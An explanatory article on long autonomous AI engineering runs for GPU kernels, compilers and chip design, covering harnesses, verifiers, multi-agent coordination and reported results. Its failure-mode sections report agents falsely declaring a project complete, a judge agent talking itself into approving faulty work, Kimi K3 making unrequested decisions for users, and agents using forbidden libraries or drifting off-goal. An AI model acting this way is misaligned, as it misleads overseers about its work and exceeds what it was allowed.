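# Long autonomous engineering runs by AI models: GPU kernels, compilers and chip design

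## What long autonomous engineering runs are

In a long autonomous engineering run, an AI model tries to finish a hard technical job over hours, days or weeks with little or no human help. AI developers have published several such runs since early 2026, and three jobs recur: speeding up the small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs), writing a compiler from scratch, and designing a chip from a written specification.

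In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced its language model Kimi K3 in a post, Kimi (2026), that describes the model tuning GPU programs alongside rival models, building a compiler for GPU code, and designing a chip to run a tiny model with K3's own architecture. Moonshot called the chip an "early proof of concept". *Kimi K3* (2026), a set of independent study notes by Diogenes / Oratis, records that the published code for the compiler and the chip is explicitly labelled as demonstrations, not products. The announcement doesn't support the conclusion that one model can now replace three engineering teams, but explaining what it does support requires some terms.

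### The parts of a run

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It has no memory between calls and stops after answering one prompt, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a terminal, and sees the results. The harness is the software around the model. It starts the model, gives it tools and tests, stores its progress and restarts it when a session ends.

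Suppose an engineer wants a faster version of softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into probabilities. The current version, called the baseline, takes 100 microseconds on a particular GPU. The engineer gives an agent a description of the operation, a terminal on a machine with that GPU, and a script that runs both versions on the same inputs, compares their outputs and times the new one. This script is the verifier, the part that automatically checks whether the work is correct and whether it is better.

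The agent's first attempt doesn't compile, so it reads the error message and fixes the code. The next version takes 60 microseconds but returns wrong answers whenever the length of the list isn't a multiple of 32, so the script rejects it. A more careful version takes 80 microseconds and every output matches, a speed-up of 100/80, or 1.25. The harness saves that version and prompts the agent to continue. The run, which includes everything from start to stop, ends six hours later when the budget runs out. The best correct version takes 50 microseconds, a speed-up of 2.

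Real systems follow much the same cycle. *ForgeKernel* (2026) describes agents that generate a candidate, compile it, check its correctness, measure its speed and revise it. The system in *CompoundingKernel* (2026) adds an archive of every version tried. A controlling model picks the next version to work on from this archive, so a slow version can later lead to the fastest one. In that system, checks outside the model decide whether a result is correct, regardless of whether the agent believes it has finished.

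A run can also contain many sessions. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Carlini used a harness built around a short loop that started a new session of Anthropic's model Claude whenever one ended, nearly 2,000 times. Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests and the environment around the model, because an agent with a faulty verifier "will solve the wrong problem". In the softmax example, if the script had tested only lists whose length is a multiple of 32, the broken 60-microsecond version would have passed, and the agent would have had no reason to look for the fault.

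None of these terms has a settled meaning, as Hugging Face acknowledges in its glossary. Some writers say "scaffold" where others say "harness". In its engineering guidance on testing agents, Anthropic calls each attempt at a task a "trial" and the checking logic a "grader". Its engineers run several trials per task because a model's output varies between attempts.

### The three jobs and who normally does them

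A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU and carries out one operation, or several fused into one. Training or running a language model means calling kernels repeatedly, so faster kernels make the same work cheaper. Specialists at chip makers and AI companies write the fast ones. Lin, Modi and colleagues say in *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, a joint project of the coding-tool company Cursor and the chip maker NVIDIA, that gains like theirs typically take highly experienced engineers months or years. The work is slow because engineers can rarely tell from the code alone how fast a kernel will be, so they have to measure each idea. They also have to repeat part of this work for new hardware. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, according to *CompoundingKernel*, most fused or low-precision operations still have no library kernel that uses the chip's fastest paths.

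A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can execute. GCC, the best-known free compiler for the C language, dates from 1987, and engineers have been extending and repairing it ever since. A compiler has to handle every legal program, however strange, and its mistakes tend to show up as faults in the programs it compiles. Carlini's agents wrote a C compiler intended to compile the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system, unrelated to GPU kernels). K3's compiler is a narrower tool for producing GPU kernels, which turns short descriptions of GPU operations into GPU code.

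Chip design starts from a specification and ends in a layout file that a factory can manufacture. Engineers describe the circuits in register-transfer level (RTL) code. Software tools turn that code into logic gates, place the gates and wire them together, while other engineers test whether the design behaves as specified. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of bringing a new leading-edge design to market at well over $400 million, and the time at 18 to 36 months for a team of hundreds. The paper presents these figures as common knowledge, and Verkor, the company behind it, builds a chip-design agent and so gains from a high estimate. The paper's explanation for the slowness is still sound. Sending a finished layout to be manufactured, known as tape-out, can cost tens of millions of dollars, which rules out fixing bugs afterwards. Teams therefore test extensively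 beforehand, and by the estimates the paper repeats, this testing often takes more than half the budget.

### Why developers choose these jobs

Kernels, compilers and chip design suit long autonomous runs mainly because a machine can check progress. An agent that works unsupervised for a week needs a signal many times an hour showing whether its last change helped. For a kernel, that signal is the running time in microseconds; for a compiler, the number of tests passed; and for a chip design, simulation results and estimates of speed, power and area. Lin and colleagues add that kernel problems have a measurable objective but no known best answer, so the system can keep improving rather than aim for a solution someone has already written down.

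Another reason is that skilled labour is scarce. Few people can write a first-rate kernel, and companies assign them to the operations that matter most, which leaves many others untuned. Krishna and colleagues describe a similar problem in hardware, where many possible chips would sell in numbers too small to justify a design team. In such cases, often nobody would do the work if an agent didn't, so even a mediocre result has some value.

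The results also feed back into AI development. According to Kimi, an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in the model's development. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reports a similar account from Anthropic, whose model took about three days to write almost all the kernels for a move to AMD GPUs. Such a job had previously taken up to a year, though the three days covered only prompt processing for one model. OpenAI, in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (2026), writes that its models are "quickly improving the chips that power AI". Each company is describing its own model, but each also has a reason beyond publicity to want the work done, since it pays for the computing.

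Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a task defined precisely enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to optimise against. Modern reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and is scored automatically, relies on such tasks. Kernels and compilers are tasks of this kind, so they are close to the best case for current models. Success on them is weak evidence about engineering work that nobody can write an automatic check for, such as deciding what a product should do.

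### How far each verifier can be trusted

Kernels are the simplest to check. The verifier runs the new kernel and a trusted reference on the same inputs, compares the outputs and times the new kernel, all within seconds or minutes. Engineers can also calculate the minimum time the hardware needs for the task, which is rarely possible for other software, so a faster result must come from cheating or a measurement error. The check can fail if the inputs are poorly chosen or the timer is unreliable. GPU arithmetic also involves rounding, so the outputs only have to match within a tolerance, which someone has to choose.

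For a compiler, the verifier is a large collection of test programs with known correct behaviour, often combined with comparison against an established compiler such as GCC. Each test takes little compute and gives a clear result, but a test suite holds only some thousands of the unlimited number of possible C programs. Carlini's compiler passed nearly all the tests in most of the suites it was run on and built several large real programs, yet Carlini says it is not a drop-in replacement for a real compiler. It falls short partly in qualities that a pass rate doesn't measure, such as how fast the compiled programs run and how easily a person could maintain the compiler's code.

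A chip design goes through a series of simulations before the chip is made. Verkor's agent ran test programs on its simulated processor and compared every step with Spike, a reference simulator for the same instruction set. Other tools then estimated from the layout whether signals would arrive in time at the intended clock speed. An error at any stage, such as a missing test program or an inaccurate model of the manufacturing process, can go undetected through the rest of the process. The only complete check is to make the chip and switch it on, which takes months and a great deal of money, so an agent can't use it as feedback during a run. Krishna and colleagues stopped at a layout file, and Moonshot reports its chip's speed from simulation.

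### Demonstrations, benchmarks and production use

Published results on these jobs come from demonstrations, benchmarks and production use, which readers easily confuse. In a demonstration, the producers pick the task, decide when to stop, and can leave a failed run unpublished. A benchmark fixes the tasks and scoring rules in advance, so that different systems face the same test and failures count. In production use, people outside the experiment depend on the output.

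Many results mix these forms. Lin and colleagues took 235 problems from a benchmark called SOL-ExecBench and reported their system's results on all of them, including the many on which it failed to beat the baseline. This removes the suspicion that they selected the best problems, but they were still evaluating their own system, with one run for each of two programming languages. Carlini calls the compiler project a "capability benchmark" because successive Claude models had attempted the same job, but it is a single task with one judge, not a public test with fixed rules.

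Kapoor and colleagues have a name for the more careful kind of demonstration: an open-world evaluation, in which researchers set an agent one or a few long, realistic tasks and then study closely what it did. They classify by overall pattern along five dimensions:

- whether the agent works in a live setting or a sealed-off one
- how long and complex the task is
- how many tasks there are
- whether people may step in when something incidental blocks the agent
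- whether the verdict rests on reading the agent's logs or on a single score

Carlini's compiler belongs in this class even though the agents had no internet access. Such a success shows that something is possible, but not how often it would happen again, and there are too few runs to rank one model above another. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed earlier examples and found that almost all of them lacked something basic, such as a record of human interventions, public logs or a clear statement of what the experiment was measuring.

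OpenAI reports that its models optimised circuits in Jalapeño, the company's first custom chip for running AI models. A summary of that report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), adds that tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements, and that AMD put some of the models' changes into a design it recently sent for manufacture. Tests on a manufactured chip are stronger evidence that the circuits work than any simulation. But OpenAI's engineers were using the models to speed up their own project, and the finished chip doesn't show who chose the problem, rejected the bad suggestions or combined the good ones.

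### Two questions to keep apart

The contrast between Jalapeño and a sealed-off run comes from two different questions, one about the artefact and one about the model. The first is whether the artefact works, which means a fast and correct kernel, a reliable compiler, or a chip fit to manufacture. The second is how much of the work the model did, how much help it had, and whether it could do it again.

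Kapoor and colleagues recount a sharp split in reactions to Carlini's compiler. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw a compiler well short of what a competent specialist would build. Both were right, but they treated two different questions as one. The compiler was poor by production standards but remarkable compared with what earlier models had managed. Carlini was interested in the second comparison from the start, and wanted to find what models can "just barely achieve today" to prepare for what they will later do reliably.

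Lin and colleagues had their system write one set of kernels in CUDA C, NVIDIA's long-established language for GPU programming, and another in CuTe DSL, a newer language that hardly appears in public training data. The choice of language matters little to a company that just wants a fast kernel, but it matters a good deal to someone judging the model. A working kernel in CuTe DSL is evidence that the system learned an unfamiliar tool from its documentation, while a kernel in CUDA C might owe more to examples the model saw in training.

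## Setting up a run that lasts hours or weeks

A language model works only with the text in its context window, which limits how much it can take in at once. Kimi K3's window holds a million tokens (words or parts of words). The agents in Carlini's compiler project wrote about 140 million tokens in two weeks, not counting what they read. A run that long doesn't fit in any model's window, so the harness has to store the project's state outside it and bring back the parts the model needs.

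When the window fills up, the harness can have the model summarise the conversation and continue from the summary (compaction), or start a new session with an empty window and a written handoff (a context reset). Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Resets fixed this when compaction didn't, though a new session starts with only the information in the handoff. Some models are also sensitive to what their history contains. Kimi warns that K3's output can become very unstable if the harness doesn't pass its earlier reasoning back to it, or if K3 takes over a session from another model.

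### A loop, a prompt and some files

Carlini's restarting loop, from February 2026, is only a few lines of shell script, which give each new Claude session the text of a prompt file and save the output to a log. The prompt describes the problem and tells the model to break it into small pieces, track its work, decide what to do next and continue until the result is perfect. The script doesn't check whether the job is finished, so the loop never stops by itself, though one session ended it by accidentally killing the process that ran it.

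The instructions also tell the model to keep detailed README and progress files and update them often, so that it can see where the project stands at the start of each session. When Claude got stuck on a bug, it often kept a running list of failed approaches so that it wouldn't repeat them in later sessions. The conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) describes an earlier Anthropic harness that used a separate first agent to set up this kind of memory. That agent turned a request such as "build a browser" into a list of features, a progress file, a start-up script and a flag for each feature showing whether it passed its tests.

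Carlini ran 16 of these loops at once. Each agent had its own container (a sealed-off environment on a computer) and its own copy of the code. They all shared one repository in git, the tool programmers use to record versions of their code and merge each other's changes. A cycle went like this:

1. The agent claims a task by writing a small text file, the lock, into a shared folder. If another agent has already claimed that task, git forces the latecomer to choose a different one.
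2. It does the work in its own copy of the code.
3. It merges in the other agents' changes, pushes the result to the shared repository and removes the lock.
4. The loop starts a new session in a fresh container.

No agent was in charge, and the agents had no other way to communicate. Most picked whatever seemed the most obvious next problem, but a few had standing roles. One merged duplicate code, since models often rewrite functions that already exist. Another criticised the design as an experienced programmer might and restructured the code. Others worked on the documentation, the compiler's own speed and the efficiency of the programs it produced.

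A long run also has to survive crashes. In Carlini's design, a crash should destroy little more than one session's unfinished work, because everything the agents have pushed is in git. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a more thorough setup that keeps a log of every event outside both the harness and the container. If the harness fails, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event.

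### Planners and workers

Cursor tried something similar to Carlini's design and gave it up. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes agents of equal rank that coordinated through one shared file, with a lock to stop them claiming the same task. Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and 20 of them got about as much done as two or three. Cursor then replaced the lock with a more forgiving mechanism, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

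Locks probably worked for Carlini because each one covered a single task, so an agent that found a task taken could move on to another, whereas Cursor's agents queued for the same file. Carlini also had a newer model and a long list of failing tests, which made the next step fairly obvious.

Cursor then tried several hierarchies, which Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*. One had a planner, an executor that carried out the plan, workers and a judge, but each round took as long as its slowest worker. Another gave planning, reviewing and merging to a single executor. It had too much to do and began writing code itself, refusing to plan and reporting that the project was complete when it wasn't. In the design that lasted, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can hand parts of the job to subplanners, which can divide them again. Each worker gets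 one task and no information about the rest of the project. When it finishes, it sends the planner a note with what it did, what it found and any concerns.

For Cursor's kernel project, Lin and colleagues used a planner that moved workers between the 235 problems according to measured performance. A single markdown file (plain text with light formatting) contained the whole coordination protocol: the output format, the rules and the tests. Carlini's prompt file has much the same role, but each of his agents chooses its own work. A planner makes more sense for Cursor's project because hundreds of separate problems shared 27 GPUs, and the system had to decide which ones should get more effort.

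There is fairly direct evidence that such design choices matter. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares an older and a newer version of Cursor's harness on the task of writing the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, with the same models and the same four hours. In the newer version, agents recorded design decisions in shared documents, a neutral agent settled merge conflicts (clashes between changes to the same code), and the system blocked changes to files that had grown too large until an agent split them up. The newer version scored between 73% and 85% on a test suite that the agents didn't know about, while the older one scored between 11% and 77%. With the model Grok 4.5, the older harness produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts in less than two hours, before Cursor paused it. The newer one produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. The harness is the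 likely cause of these differences, since the models were the same. But Cursor changed many things at once and reports only one run for each combination, so it's hard to say which changes helped.

### A supervisor for a single agent

NVIDIA's AVO, short for Agentic Variation Operators, takes a different approach. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, start from evolutionary search, a method that keeps a collection of scored programs and repeatedly makes new ones from old ones. In earlier systems of this kind, a fixed algorithm picks the parents and the language model writes a new candidate:

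$$\text{Vary}(P_t) = \text{Generate}(\text{Sample}(P_t))$$

Here $P_t$ is the collection of programs and scores at step $t$, and the model is responsible only for Generate. AVO gives the entire step to an agent:

$$\text{Vary}(P_t) = \text{Agent}(P_t, K, f)$$

$K$ is a knowledge base of programming guides, hardware documentation and existing kernels. The scoring function $f$ is the verifier and gives incorrect kernels a score of zero. The agent decides which old versions to reread, what to change and when to test, and may make many attempts within a step. AVO commits a new version to git, with its score, only if it is correct and at least as fast as the best one so far.

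These saved versions are part of what NVIDIA calls persistent memory, which also includes test results, compiler messages, measurements and the agent's accumulated reasoning. The other addition is a supervisor that intervenes only when the agent has run out of ideas or keeps making edits that don't improve the score. It then reviews the whole history of the run and suggests several new directions, but it doesn't hand out tasks as Cursor's planner does. In a seven-day run on attention kernels, which compute one of the central operations in language models, the main agent still decided what to inspect, change and test.

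Chen and colleagues measured what each part contributes by removing it and repeating the search, with 24 hours for each of two kernels (lower times are better):

| Version of AVO | Attention kernel | Mixture-of-experts kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 18.39 µs | 327.16 µs |
| Without the supervisor | 34.57 µs | 484.01 µs |
| Without the knowledge base | 18.84 µs | 373.69 µs |

Each condition has only one reported time, and agents' results vary from run to run, so the gap between 18.39 and 18.84 could easily be luck. The supervisor's effect is much larger and appears on both kernels.

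### Choosing between them

A single agent can't conflict with other agents, and it can do a lot if its instructions are good. Choi (2026), in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex worked on a design tool for about 25 hours without interruption. Four markdown files guided it: a specification that included a definition of "done", a plan divided into milestones, instructions on how to work, and a running record of progress and decisions. After each milestone, the agent ran a set of checks and had to fix any failures before moving on.

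Lin argues that single agents drift because they have to hold the overall goal and the current detail in the same context, and that giving planning and coding to separate agents avoids this. This is plausible, but newer models seem to need less help. Anthropic found that its context resets had become "dead weight" with Claude Opus 4.5, which no longer rushed to finish. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, November 2026) tested four recent combinations of model and harness on building 3D browser games from scratch. The median build took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours, depending on the combination. The agents rarely lost track of the goal, perhaps partly because they wrote a plan first. Even so, the best combination scored only 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether the games worked as specified.

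Parallel agents help most when the work can be split into independent tasks. Carlini's agents could each take a different failing test, but when they started compiling the Linux kernel, all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. They became useful again only after a new test setup, which used GCC as a reference, let them work on different files.

Several agents can also work on the same problem and share what they find. Chen and colleagues ran eight copies of AVO for 32 hours on each of three kernels, either in isolation or exchanging versions every four hours. The kernels from the sharing runs took 4.0% to 12.6% less time to execute than the best from the isolated runs. PyTorch's *KernelFalcon* keeps its workers apart so that one worker's errors don't clutter another's context. Ordinary Python code, not a planner model, starts the workers and stops them all as soon as one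 kernel passes. This works for KernelFalcon because any correct kernel is enough, whereas AVO searches for the fastest one and benefits from combining good ideas.

A supervisor is most useful in a long search by one agent. AVO's speed improved in jumps separated by plateaus, so a run that has stopped improving may be finished or may need a new idea. An agent caught up in the details will have trouble telling which.

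### Writing tests for an agent

Tests guide all of these systems, and an agent needs different things from them than a person does. Carlini's test script prints a few lines at most, because thousands of lines of output would fill the context window with text the agent doesn't need. The script writes the details to a log file, where each error has its own line with the word ERROR and the reason, so the agent can search for errors instead of reading the whole file. It also calculates the totals in advance. PyTorch also recommends specific feedback, because a worker can do more with the size and position of the largest numerical error than with a message that the output is wrong.

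Running every test after every change would take far too long, so by default Carlini's script runs a random 1% or 10% of them. Different agents get different samples, but each agent always gets the same one, so a new failure means that a recent change broke something, not that the agent is running that test for the first time.

Giving each agent a different sample spreads testing across the whole suite, but the agents can still miss some tests. If 16 agents each draw an independent 10% sample, the chance that a particular test is in none of the samples is 0.9 to the power of 16, or about 19%. With 1% samples it is about 85%. Someone therefore still has to run the full suite from time to time.

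### How long runs go wrong

Agents can drift from their goal during a long run. *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* (2026), from the AI chip maker Cerebras, describes an example. Engineers left agents running overnight to fit a very large language model onto eight consumer graphics cards, using 20% of its usual memory. The model consisted of many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and the agents were meant to work out which ones to load and when. By morning they were instead investigating how few experts the model needs to keep 95% of its accuracy. They tested this by masking experts that were still in memory, which made the model worse without saving any space.

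The answer, about 37%, was somewhat useful, but it stayed in the repository, where later sessions read it and went further off course. Starting a fresh session doesn't prevent this, because the new session relies on the same files to continue the project, including any mistakes in them. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) likewise recommends watching what passes from one agent to the next.

Cerebras removed the distracting material, gave each experiment its own clean directory, made the checks stricter and more frequent, and steered the agents back to the original question. Its engineers had no such trouble in another project, where each session ran one five-minute experiment and the harness automatically kept or discarded the result. The two projects had different goals as well as different harnesses, so the comparison is only suggestive.

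Drift is hard to catch because each step looks reasonable by itself. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may not follow its plan, and that a check at the end may find the problem only after much of the effort has been wasted. It proposes training a second agent to notice drift and correct it during the run.

Models also tend to overrate their own work and declare it finished too soon. Anthropic had a separate agent judge the work by clicking through the finished application as a user would. At first this agent was lenient too. It found real faults, then reasoned its way into approving the work anyway. Anthropic had to rewrite its instructions several times to make it reasonably strict, but this was still easier than making the first agent critical of its own work.

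When a new feature breaks an old one, tests that used to pass start to fail. This happened often near the end of Carlini's compiler project, so Carlini added continuous integration, a system that tests each change and is meant to reject any that breaks existing code. Later attempts to fix the compiler's remaining limitations still frequently broke something else, and Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

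When Cursor required every change to be completely correct, Lin reports, one small error could stop the whole system while many agents all tried to fix it. Cursor decided to tolerate a small, steady number of errors, and Lin suggests a final clean-up before release. The right level of strictness probably depends on the number of agents. AVO can require a correct kernel every time because it has only one agent, so no others are held up while it works.

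**A poor sense of time.** A model receives tokens but has no clock, as *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains, so its logs can show long stretches of activity with little progress. Carlini found that Claude would spend hours running tests if nothing stopped it, so he made the small test sample the default. Displaying the time left can help. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) reports that negotiating agents with a time limit often did much better when they could see how much time remained. Negotiations are very different from week-long engineering runs, but a harness can display the remaining time with almost no overhead.

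**Stagnation** occurs when the agent keeps editing but the best score stays flat. Chen and colleagues use the supervisor to address this, and they saw it take three forms in AVO's logs. The agent fixed one compilation error only to expose another, alternated between fast but incorrect kernels and correct but slow ones, or made changes that slowed the kernel by overusing the GPU's limited fast storage or leaving parts of the chip idle.

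Kimi lists "excessive proactiveness" among K3's limitations. When K3 meets a minor problem or an ambiguous instruction, it may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. Kimi links this to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks, so the same training may produce both this tendency and K3's ability to keep going without help. Kimi suggests stating explicit limits in the system prompt or in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions, but doesn't report how well this works.

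Cursor's agents were supposed to build a web browser from scratch but used some outside libraries anyway. Lin reports that naming the forbidden libraries in a later run corrected this. Lin also found that firm prohibitions, such as "no partial implementations", worked better than reminders to finish the job. Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* describes having the agent propose a plan and wait for approval, because a slightly wrong assumption at the start can ruin everything that follows. Rules and plans cover only the decisions someone anticipated. A person has to find the others by reading the record afterwards, which is easier if the agent has kept a log of its decisions, as Choi's did.

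## Optimising GPU kernels: the procedure and the results

A GPU kernel reads its inputs from the GPU's main memory, does arithmetic on them and writes the results back. The GPU can move data and calculate at the same time, so whichever takes longer sets the pace. A kernel that moves $B$ bytes and performs $F$ arithmetic operations therefore needs at least

$$t_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{B}{\text{memory bandwidth}},\ \frac{F}{\text{peak arithmetic rate}}\right)$$

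The roofline model compares the time a kernel needs to move its data with the time it needs to do its arithmetic. If moving the data takes longer, the kernel is memory-bound and faster arithmetic won't help it. If the arithmetic takes longer, the kernel is compute-bound.

A kernel that adds two tensors (arrays of numbers) of a billion elements each has to read both inputs and write the output. In BF16, a common format that uses two bytes per number, each tensor takes up 2 GB, so the kernel moves 6 GB. This takes at least 1.25 ms on NVIDIA's H200 GPU, which has 4.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The billion additions take a small fraction of that time, because the chip can do tens of trillions per second, so the kernel is memory-bound.

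Now suppose the next operation is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A separate ReLU kernel has to read the 2 GB of sums back from memory and write 2 GB of results. This adds 4 GB of traffic and 0.83 ms, for a total of 2.08 ms. A fused kernel applies the ReLU to each sum before writing it, so it moves only the original 6 GB and the minimum time is still 1.25 ms. It does the same arithmetic as the two separate kernels but can be 1.67 times as fast.

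Large matrix multiplications are usually compute-bound. Multiplying two matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers takes about 1.1 trillion operations, but the inputs and output fill only 0.4 GB in BF16. If the GPU can do 1,000 trillion operations per second, the arithmetic takes at least 1.1 ms and the memory traffic takes less than 0.1 ms, so the engineer tries to keep the arithmetic units busy.

Attention can be either, depending on how someone writes the kernel. A language model computes attention in many parallel "heads", each of which evaluates

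$$O = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ each hold $d$ numbers per token, and $QK^\top$ holds a score for every pair of tokens. For a sequence of 32,768 tokens, that is about a billion scores, or 2.1 GB in BF16. With $d = 128$, the three inputs and the output together take only 34 MB. A simple kernel writes all the scores to memory and reads them back, which makes it memory-bound. As Chen and colleagues explain, FlashAttention kernels avoid this by working on one block of scores at a time. They keep a running maximum and a running sum for the softmax, and rescale the partial output whenever a new block contains a larger score. They never store the full table, so on modern GPUs the limit shifts from memory to arithmetic.

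### The agent's cycle

The agent follows the same cycle as in the softmax example, but it can also profile the kernel before rewriting it. A profiler records what the hardware did while the kernel ran, such as how much of the peak bandwidth it used and how long its threads waited. For the addition and the ReLU, a profile might show both kernels at 90% of peak bandwidth with the arithmetic units almost idle. The agent can conclude that only reducing memory traffic will help, and fuse the two kernels. If the fused kernel gives the right output in 1.35 ms, it is already close to the 1.25 ms limit, so the agent would gain more by optimising something else.

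Timing a kernel accurately takes many repetitions, so it makes sense not to do it for every attempt. *KernelBrain* (Che and Peng, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that first compiles each candidate and compares its output with the reference, which can eliminate a broken kernel in milliseconds. Kernels that pass are timed in several rounds, starting with few repetitions and input sizes and using more of both in later rounds. Later rounds may also add a profile, which the harness puts into the prompt for the next rewrite. Candidates' speeds differ enough to justify this staged timing. In the first round for one attention task, the best was about 31 times as fast as the worst, and Che and Peng warn that two kernels differing by a single line can perform very differently.

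Most of the rewrites combine a few standard techniques, and fusion is often the easiest. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* gives an example from a small model that the lab trained to write kernels. The task was a transposed convolution, which takes a lot of computation, followed by five operations that take little: add a bias, clamp, scale, clamp again and divide. The model left the convolution to PyTorch, the framework in which most researchers write their models, and fused the other five operations into one kernel. Separate kernels would have read and written the whole tensor five times, while the fused kernel does so once. In a similar task, the model tried to replace every operation, including the convolution, and never finished the program.

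Tiling means loading a block of data into the GPU's small, fast on-chip memory and reusing it as many times as possible before fetching the next. If a kernel for the matrix multiplication above fetched its inputs again for every number in the output, it would move 2.2 TB and take nearly half a second. Computing the output in blocks of 128 by 128 lets the kernel use each number 128 times per fetch, which cuts the data moved to 17 GB. Larger blocks and the GPU's cache can remove much of the rest.

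Using fewer bits per number also reduces traffic, and GPUs can often do low-precision arithmetic faster. With four-bit numbers, the addition would move 1.5 GB instead of 6 GB. But the results would be less precise, so the task usually specifies the format. In one of Cursor and NVIDIA's problems, the inputs and an intermediate result were in NVFP4, a four-bit format with only 16 possible values. Converting numbers to it was the bottleneck. Lin and colleagues report that the agent replaced the usual scaling and rounding with precomputed thresholds that map each number directly to one of the 16 values. Together with other changes, this made the kernel 39% faster than its baseline.

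The remaining gains come mostly from hardware-specific instructions and careful scheduling. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, special instructions load blocks of data in the background or multiply small matrices, and a fast kernel has to keep several of these going at once. Three changes that NVIDIA's AVO agent made to its attention kernel show how fine the adjustments become:

- Version 19 checked at every step whether the running maximum had changed, and skipped the rescaling if it hadn't. The check forced groups of threads to synchronise, which cost more than the skipped work saved. Version 20 always rescales, by a factor of 1 if nothing has changed. This raised speed by 8.1% for ordinary attention and 1.6% for causal attention, in which a token can only use the tokens before it.
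- The kernel works on two blocks of queries at once. Up to version 29, the threads that finish the output waited until both blocks were ready. In version 30 they start on the first while the GPU is still multiplying the second, for a gain of 1.1% (0.4% for causal attention).
- Registers are the fastest storage on the chip, and FlashAttention-4 gives 192 to each group of softmax threads, 80 to each group that corrects the output and 48 to the others. AVO's kernel originally copied this. A profile showed that the correction threads were running out and using slower memory, so the agent changed the split to 184, 88 and 56. Ordinary attention became 2.1% faster, and causal attention stayed about the same.

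The last change depended on a profile, but it's not clear that agents generally benefit from profilers. *Omokage* (2026) tested 28 models on 30 GPU kernels from high-performance computing. With a profiler, Claude Opus 5.5 made 9 of 29 kernels faster and 9 slower, and most other models rarely used one even when the prompt told them to. The strongest models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, each changed the underlying algorithm on three to five kernels. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* produced kernels 2.02 times as fast as before on 100 simple tasks after its developers added hardware measurements to the loop. But the earlier version aimed only at correctness, so some of that gain probably comes from trying to make the kernels fast at all.

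A profile can also miss the problem because it covers the wrong part of the system. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked two agents to match FlashAttention-3 on an H200. One, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked alone with documentation, a store of lessons from earlier steps and a profile of every candidate. After 62 hours its kernel ran at half the speed of FlashAttention-3, and all the real progress had come in the first 35 of 133 steps. The agent had recorded a hardware limit in its notes as definitive, although FlashAttention-3 doesn't run into it, and each new session started with that conclusion but not the reasoning behind it. Of the run's 313 kernels, 312 were correct, which the researchers take as a sign that the agent never tried anything risky.

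The other agent, KernelSeek, got short questions from a person and reached 1.13 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 on the same tests. At one point it claimed it could go no faster. A question then prompted it to profile the code that launches the kernel from the CPU, where it found an unnecessary step taking 2 to 5 microseconds per call. Removing that step raised its average speed from 1.02 to 1.13 times that of FlashAttention-3. The person wrote no kernel code, but knew enough about such systems to ask for the right measurement. Each agent had only one run, and KernelSeek had already spent two days on a closely related task, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much the questions contributed. However, that earlier work is unlikely to explain all of a difference this large.

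### What the main runs achieved

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) was an important predecessor that used evolutionary search with a fixed selection algorithm. Oliaro and colleagues credit it with making a FlashAttention kernel 32% faster.

The model has more control in the 2026 runs, but their results are harder to compare because nearly every run uses a different baseline. The main runs are below. The Qwen figures come from *Qwen3.7*, Alibaba Cloud's May 2026 introduction of the model.

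| Run | Hardware | Duration | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor and NVIDIA | 27 B200 GPUs | 3 weeks | PyTorch code optimised by a single agent | 1.38 times as fast, geometric mean over 235 problems |
| AVO | B200 | 7 days | cuDNN and FlashAttention-4 | Up to 3.5% and 10.5% faster |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba's Zhenwu M890 | 35 hours | Triton code from SGLang | 10.0 times as fast, geometric mean |
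| Kimi K3 | H200 and another vendor's chip | Up to 24 hours per model | Rival models on four tasks | Close to Claude Fable 5, well ahead of three others |
| KernelSeek, with human questions | H200 and B200 | 16 sessions over 7 weeks | Fastest available kernel for each case | 1.10 and 1.07 times as fast, geometric mean |

The geometric mean is the usual way to average speed-ups because gains and losses count equally. If one kernel doubles in speed and another halves, the geometric mean of their speed-ups is 1, whereas the arithmetic mean is 1.25.

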